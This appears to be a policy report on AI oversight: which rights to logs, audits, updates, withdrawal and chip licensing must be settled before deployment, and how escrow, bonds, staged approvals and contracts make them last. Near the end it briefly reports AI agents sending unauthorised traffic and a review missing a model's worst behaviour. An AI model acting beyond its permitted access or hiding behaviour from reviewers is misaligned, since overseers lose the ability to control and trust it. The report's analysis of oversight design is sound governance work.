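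## Which rights have to be settled before deployment, and how can they be made to last?

A developer or regulator that cannot secure all the oversight rights it wants at once should start with those it could not get later. The test is whether using a right later will require something that another party controls by then. For example, a developer might want to read a customer's logs after deployment. If it hosts the model, it already has the logs and can decide then how closely to read them. If the model runs on the customer's closed network, the developer will need the customer's permission, and the customer has little reason to give it once it has the model.

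### Which rights can wait?

Which rights have to be settled before deployment depends on who wants them and where the model runs. Hosted access leaves the developer with nearly everything it needs, but a regulator or outside tester still depends on the developer. In the table, "Before" means that the party should have an enforceable right before deployment.

| Right | Hosted access | Isolated deployment | Open weights |
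|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Before, because the developer controls the launch date | Before delivery, because outsiders will then need the customer's permission | Before, because a bad result cannot bring copies back |
| Access to logs | The developer can wait; outsiders need a right before, or a law later | Before, because the customer holds the records | Not available, except from companies that host the model |
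| Refusal of updates | Before, because the customer needs the developer to keep the old version running | The customer can refuse anyway, so the developer needs a duty to install safety fixes before delivery | Users can always keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can wait; the customer should agree a notice period before | Before, through a lock or a duty to delete | Impossible after publication |
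| Audits | Outsiders need a right before, or a law later | Before, because the customer controls the building | Auditors can examine the developer later, but not most users |
| Incident reports | A law can add the duty later if the developer has kept records | Before, because only the customer sees incidents | A law can later bind companies it can find |
| Security of weights | Before training ends, because nobody can undo a theft | Before delivery | No longer relevant |
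| Limits on use | The developer can wait; a customer that needs a particular use should secure it before | Before, because the customer controls the machine | Before, through training and the licence, though users can get round both |

Where the table mentions a later law, waiting is possible but risky. A legislature can impose duties on a company in its territory without the company's consent, but by then the company may have more money to spend on lobbying.

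Developers' duty to keep records has to be settled before deployment, because nobody can inspect last year's logs if the developer deleted them after 30 days. A regulator can often decide later who may read the records, so if it does not yet know what it will need, it could start by requiring developers to keep certain records for two years. Stored logs can leak, though, and may contain private conversations.

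### Stages and review dates

Delivering a system in stages gives a developer something to withhold after the contract begins. Suppose a contract is worth 100 to a customer and the developer delivers the system in four equal parts. After the first delivery, a customer that breaks the terms loses the remaining 75. After the third it loses 25, and after the fourth it loses nothing. The developer therefore needs something it can still withhold after the last delivery, such as support or an option on the next version.

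A regulator can also require approval in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a system in which developers would eventually need approval before a very large training run and again before release. Companies that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips for such a run. The threat of losing access to chips would remain after any single release, since developers keep needing new ones.

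Stages work badly if people treat the next approval as routine. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. They suggest that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it, and state in advance what that team must finish before the next step. A company could still set an easy requirement, and a review that finishes on time can be wrong.

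Review dates let the parties correct terms that turn out badly, but how well this works depends on what happens if they cannot agree. If the old terms continue, whoever likes them has no reason to negotiate. If the contract lapses, the party that needs the model more is under pressure to concede. A lapse stops the service when the developer hosts the model. If the model runs on the customer's closed network, the customer would still have a working copy, and the developer would have to sue to stop its use.

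The stronger party can also use a review to reopen every term, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's usage limits when the two discussed a new platform. The parties can reduce this danger by specifying in the contract which events reopen which terms. For instance, a serious incident might reopen the safeguards but not the price.

### Escrow, bonds and penalties

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. A hospital that fears losing its model could ask the developer to deposit a copy of the weights, to be released if the developer goes bankrupt. A developer that fears misuse could ask a customer to deposit encrypted logs, which the escrow agent would open only after a serious incident. Neither side then has to rely on the other's future cooperation.

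The escrow agent has to decide whether the release condition has occurred, and a government may be able to pressure the agent. A deposited copy of the weights also gives thieves another target. Releasing the weights is irreversible, so a mistaken release does far more harm than a mistaken refusal that a court can correct the following week.

A bond is a sum that a party deposits and loses if it breaks its promise. Like the penalty for breaking a usage limit, a bond deters a breach only if it exceeds the gain from the breach divided by the chance of detection. If a party would gain 2 million euros from a breach, the bond must exceed 20 million euros when the chance of detection is 10 percent, but only 5 million if inspections raise that chance to 40 percent. Some public agencies may have no legal authority to deposit a bond.

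Insurance gives another company a reason to look for risks. An insurer that would have to pay for an incident can demand inspections and charge careless customers more. Rosenbacke and colleagues want insurers, cloud companies and investors to make independent supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. But an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has no financial reason to prevent catastrophic losses beyond that.

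Statutory penalties bind a company even if it never agreed to them. But a $1 million fine still deters only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company, even if detection is certain, and it often isn't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own figures for the computation they used in training, and had no independent technical way to check them. Legislatures can also repeal penalties, though usually less easily than a company can rewrite its own policy.

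### Chips that stop without a licence

Some researchers want the hardware to enforce an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip may perform a fixed number of calculations before it needs a new licence. An outside authority signs the licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. A person can carry the licence in, so the chip needs no permanent internet connection and the method could in principle work on a closed network. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds an expiry date, which lets the authority cancel a licence by not renewing it.

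Whoever holds the signing key has the real power, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out. That could be a regulator, an escrow agent or several parties together. If five parties share the key and three must sign to renew a licence, any three can stop the chip by refusing to sign. Designers would still have to decide what happens if some of the five do not answer.

Nobody has yet built a working licensing system for AI chips. In one proposed scheme, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. Some of the parts for such a system exist. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Nvidia's H100 can count its own calculations, but its counters were meant for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware, the chip's built-in software.

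*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, enough would be in use sometime between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. A firmware update might add licences to existing chips sooner, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such an update as very unlikely to be secure against a state. Cameras and other ways of detecting tampering could help if inspectors can enter the building where the chips are kept.

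Disabling a licensed chip also stops everything running on it, including harmless work. To control one particular model, the developer would have to deliver its weights encrypted, so that only licensed chips could unlock them. This cannot work for open weights, which people can run on ordinary chips they already own. Foreign governments are also unlikely to buy chips that another country can switch off, unless they share control of the key.

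### Who can say no?

All these designs need a person or body with the authority to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside and outside an AI company can stop a model, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They want answers that include a named person, a date, a number and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop a model.

The proposal has three steps, each more binding than the one before. A company can start alone by publishing who holds each power. A contract would then give an independent supervisor the authority to block a few actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid its own supervisor. Finally, a law would make the arrangement last.

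Publication is easy, but a company can meet the requirement by stating that nobody outside it can stop anything. The contract would do more, though Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a developer facing a stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed. This deals with Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that rivals would carry on, but it doesn't restrain a strong rival that never signs. Three of the researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such procedures.

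They also point to a developer's own outside commitments, citing an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with such commitments has less freedom to slow down later, because it owes the money even if its revenue does not grow as planned.

Suppose the whole sum were due in equal payments over ten years. The company would then owe about $26 billion during a six-month delay to a new model. Much of that money would not be wasted, because the company could use the machines to serve customers or test its models. But if it had counted on revenue from the new model to pay for them, its lenders and shareholders would press it to release the model on time.

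A developer that wants to be able to pause therefore has to negotiate with its suppliers before it signs contracts with them. It could ask for the right to resell capacity, or to postpone deliveries after a serious safety finding. Suppliers would charge for these rights, and a regulator could check whether the developer had bought them, since a company's promise to pause is hard to believe if its contracts mean that pausing would bankrupt it.

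### Promising before the stakes are known

A company may accept a costly obligation more readily while it still expects never to have to meet it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of any unprecedented profits, such as profits equal to 1 percent or more of the world's economic output. A shorter paper of the same name (O'Keefe, Flynn et al., 2019) had suggested a sliding scale.

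| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion a year. But a company that in 2019 saw a 1 percent chance of earning such profits by 2060 would have valued the entire obligation at only about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave about $447 million that year. The same reasoning favours agreeing on strict safeguards for abilities that no model has yet, while every developer still thinks a rival may reach them first.

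*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that once the payment is due, breaking the agreement would usually be cheaper than keeping it. A judge might dismiss the expected profits as speculation, or the company might sell its technology to an innocent buyer that had never signed the agreement. If a company owed $488 billion and had a 40 percent chance of being forced to pay, refusing would cost it about $195 billion on average, plus legal fees.

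OpenAI made a similar promise and later dropped it. Its old structure capped investors' profits at 100 times their original stake, with anything above that going to its charity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In May 2025 OpenAI said the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. The restructuring that Fortune (2025) reported on 28 October removed the cap and gave Microsoft a 27 percent stake worth around $135 billion.

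The charity received ordinary shares, so it may still gain a great deal. But the attorneys general who supervised the restructuring did not insist on keeping the cap, and it seems nobody else could have. To last, an early promise needs an outside party with both the right to enforce it and a reason to do so years later.

### Rules made too early or too late

The main objection to settling rights early is that nobody yet knows which ones will matter. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive because people have built their lives and businesses around the technology.

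Both halves of this dilemma apply to AI. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the model's worst behaviour, and OpenAI's users fought to keep GPT-4o. Waiting to learn more about a system can make it harder to control, but setting rules early can delay something useful, as strict trial requirements can delay a drug.

An early rule can also address the wrong danger. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that many people in the 1970s considered nuclear power the leading example of an unmanageable risk. It cites a projection of about 4,000 early cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A government that blocked nuclear plants and burned more coal instead would have made its citizens less safe.

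The EU's AI Act may already have a milder form of this problem. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or sixteenfold in two years. At that rate, a fixed threshold soon covers models far from the leading edge. It can also miss a smaller model that becomes more capable through distillation or by spending longer on each answer. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but has no automatic formula for changing it.

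Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that he favoured decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply. He recommended keeping several options open, using small units instead of a few huge ones, and avoiding large unrecoverable costs. By that standard, a developer should offer hosted access before it publishes weights, and a government should avoid depending on a single model.

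Experience since 1980 also shows that late control sometimes works. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before cutting their emissions. They succeeded largely because they understood how exhaust fumes did harm. Control was harder when the harm was of a new type or depended on how people chose to use a technology. The article lists AI among technologies so broad that rules for the whole category are likely to cover too much in some places and too little in others.

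The best reply to Collingridge is to secure two kinds of rights early: rights to information and rights to revise the rules. Developers can be required to keep logs before anyone knows which harms will appear in them. The article also argues that controls adopted without that knowledge must be easy to tighten, loosen or redirect.

The option to revise a rule can make it worth adopting. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year for five years, and the danger it addresses has a one in five chance of being real. If the danger is real, the rule prevents harm worth 100, so its expected benefit is 20. Keeping the rule for all five years would cost 50, which is more than the expected benefit. Now suppose that a review after one year reveals whether the danger is real, and the government drops the rule if it isn't. The expected cost is then 10 for the first year plus a one in five chance of paying another 40,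 or 18 in total, so the rule is worth having.

If the government could add the rule a year later with the same benefit, it would do better to wait, because the expected cost would be only 8. The case for acting early therefore depends on whether acting later would still work. That case is strong for open weights and closed networks, and much weaker for hosted models.

Rights to information and revision fail if irreversible harm comes before the review, and they are of little use for weights that a developer has already published. They also fail if nobody understands the available evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Some rules are also hard to remove even when they prove useless, because companies that have paid to comply may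 want to keep rules that shut out smaller rivals.

### An invented purchase

In an invented example, a ports agency wants a model on a closed network to search seized documents and draft reports. After paying for it, the agency would gain 10 million euros a year from this model or 7 million from the best alternative, so it will accept clauses that cost it less than 3 million a year.

The developer wants logs and inspections, which would cost the agency 1.5 million a year, a licence file that expires, which would cost it 1 million, and help testing the next version, which would cost it another 1 million. The total of 3.5 million is too much. The developer should give up the testing programme for now, because it can ask again when it has the next version to offer. It may get less by then if a rival has caught up, but it would have almost no chance of adding inspections or an expiry date after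 delivery.

The two sides should agree on these clauses before delivery:

| Clause | Terms | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Searches and draft reports only; any other use needs written consent, and an arbitrator with security clearance settles disputes within ten days | The agency could start a new use without asking |
| Acceptance test | An outside tester gets four weeks with the finished version | A bad result no longer holds up the sale once the agency has paid |
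| Logs and inspections | The agency keeps logs for two years, and a cleared inspector reads a random sample twice a year | The agency controls the records and the building |
| Incident reports | The agency reports serious incidents within 72 hours | Only its staff will see them |
| Safety fixes | The developer must supply them; the agency tests and installs serious ones within 30 days but may refuse other updates | Each side could stop cooperating |
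| Security | Sealed machines, a list of authorised staff and no further copies | Nobody can undo a leak |
| Expiry | The model needs a new licence file every three months, with 60 days' grace | The agency could refuse to install a lock later |
| Failed talks | The current version runs for one more year on the same terms, and the agency then deletes it in front of a witness | Otherwise the agency could keep it indefinitely |

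Other matters can wait for the next version:

- its price and abilities
- uses that nobody has yet proposed, since the contract forbids them until both sides agree
- tests for abilities the current model lacks
- a larger sample of logs than the agreed minimum
- a change from a software lock to licensed chips, if these become available

The expiry clause will be the hardest to negotiate, because the agency will fear that the developer might withhold a licence file to win an unrelated argument. An escrow agent could hold all the files from the start and release each one on time unless the arbitrator finds a serious breach. The 60-day grace period would keep the model running through an emergency or a dispute. The agency's engineers might still be able to remove a software lock, so the developer also needs the inspections. Even a witnessed deletion cannot prove that no other copy exists.

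A government customer can still put pressure on the developer outside the contract. Anthropic was the only AI developer with models on the US military's classified systems, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), but this did not protect it from the Pentagon's powers over contractors. A ports agency probably has no such powers, but its ministry might. The developer could ask the ministry to sign the contract too and promise not to retaliate over disagreements about permitted uses, though a later government could change the law.
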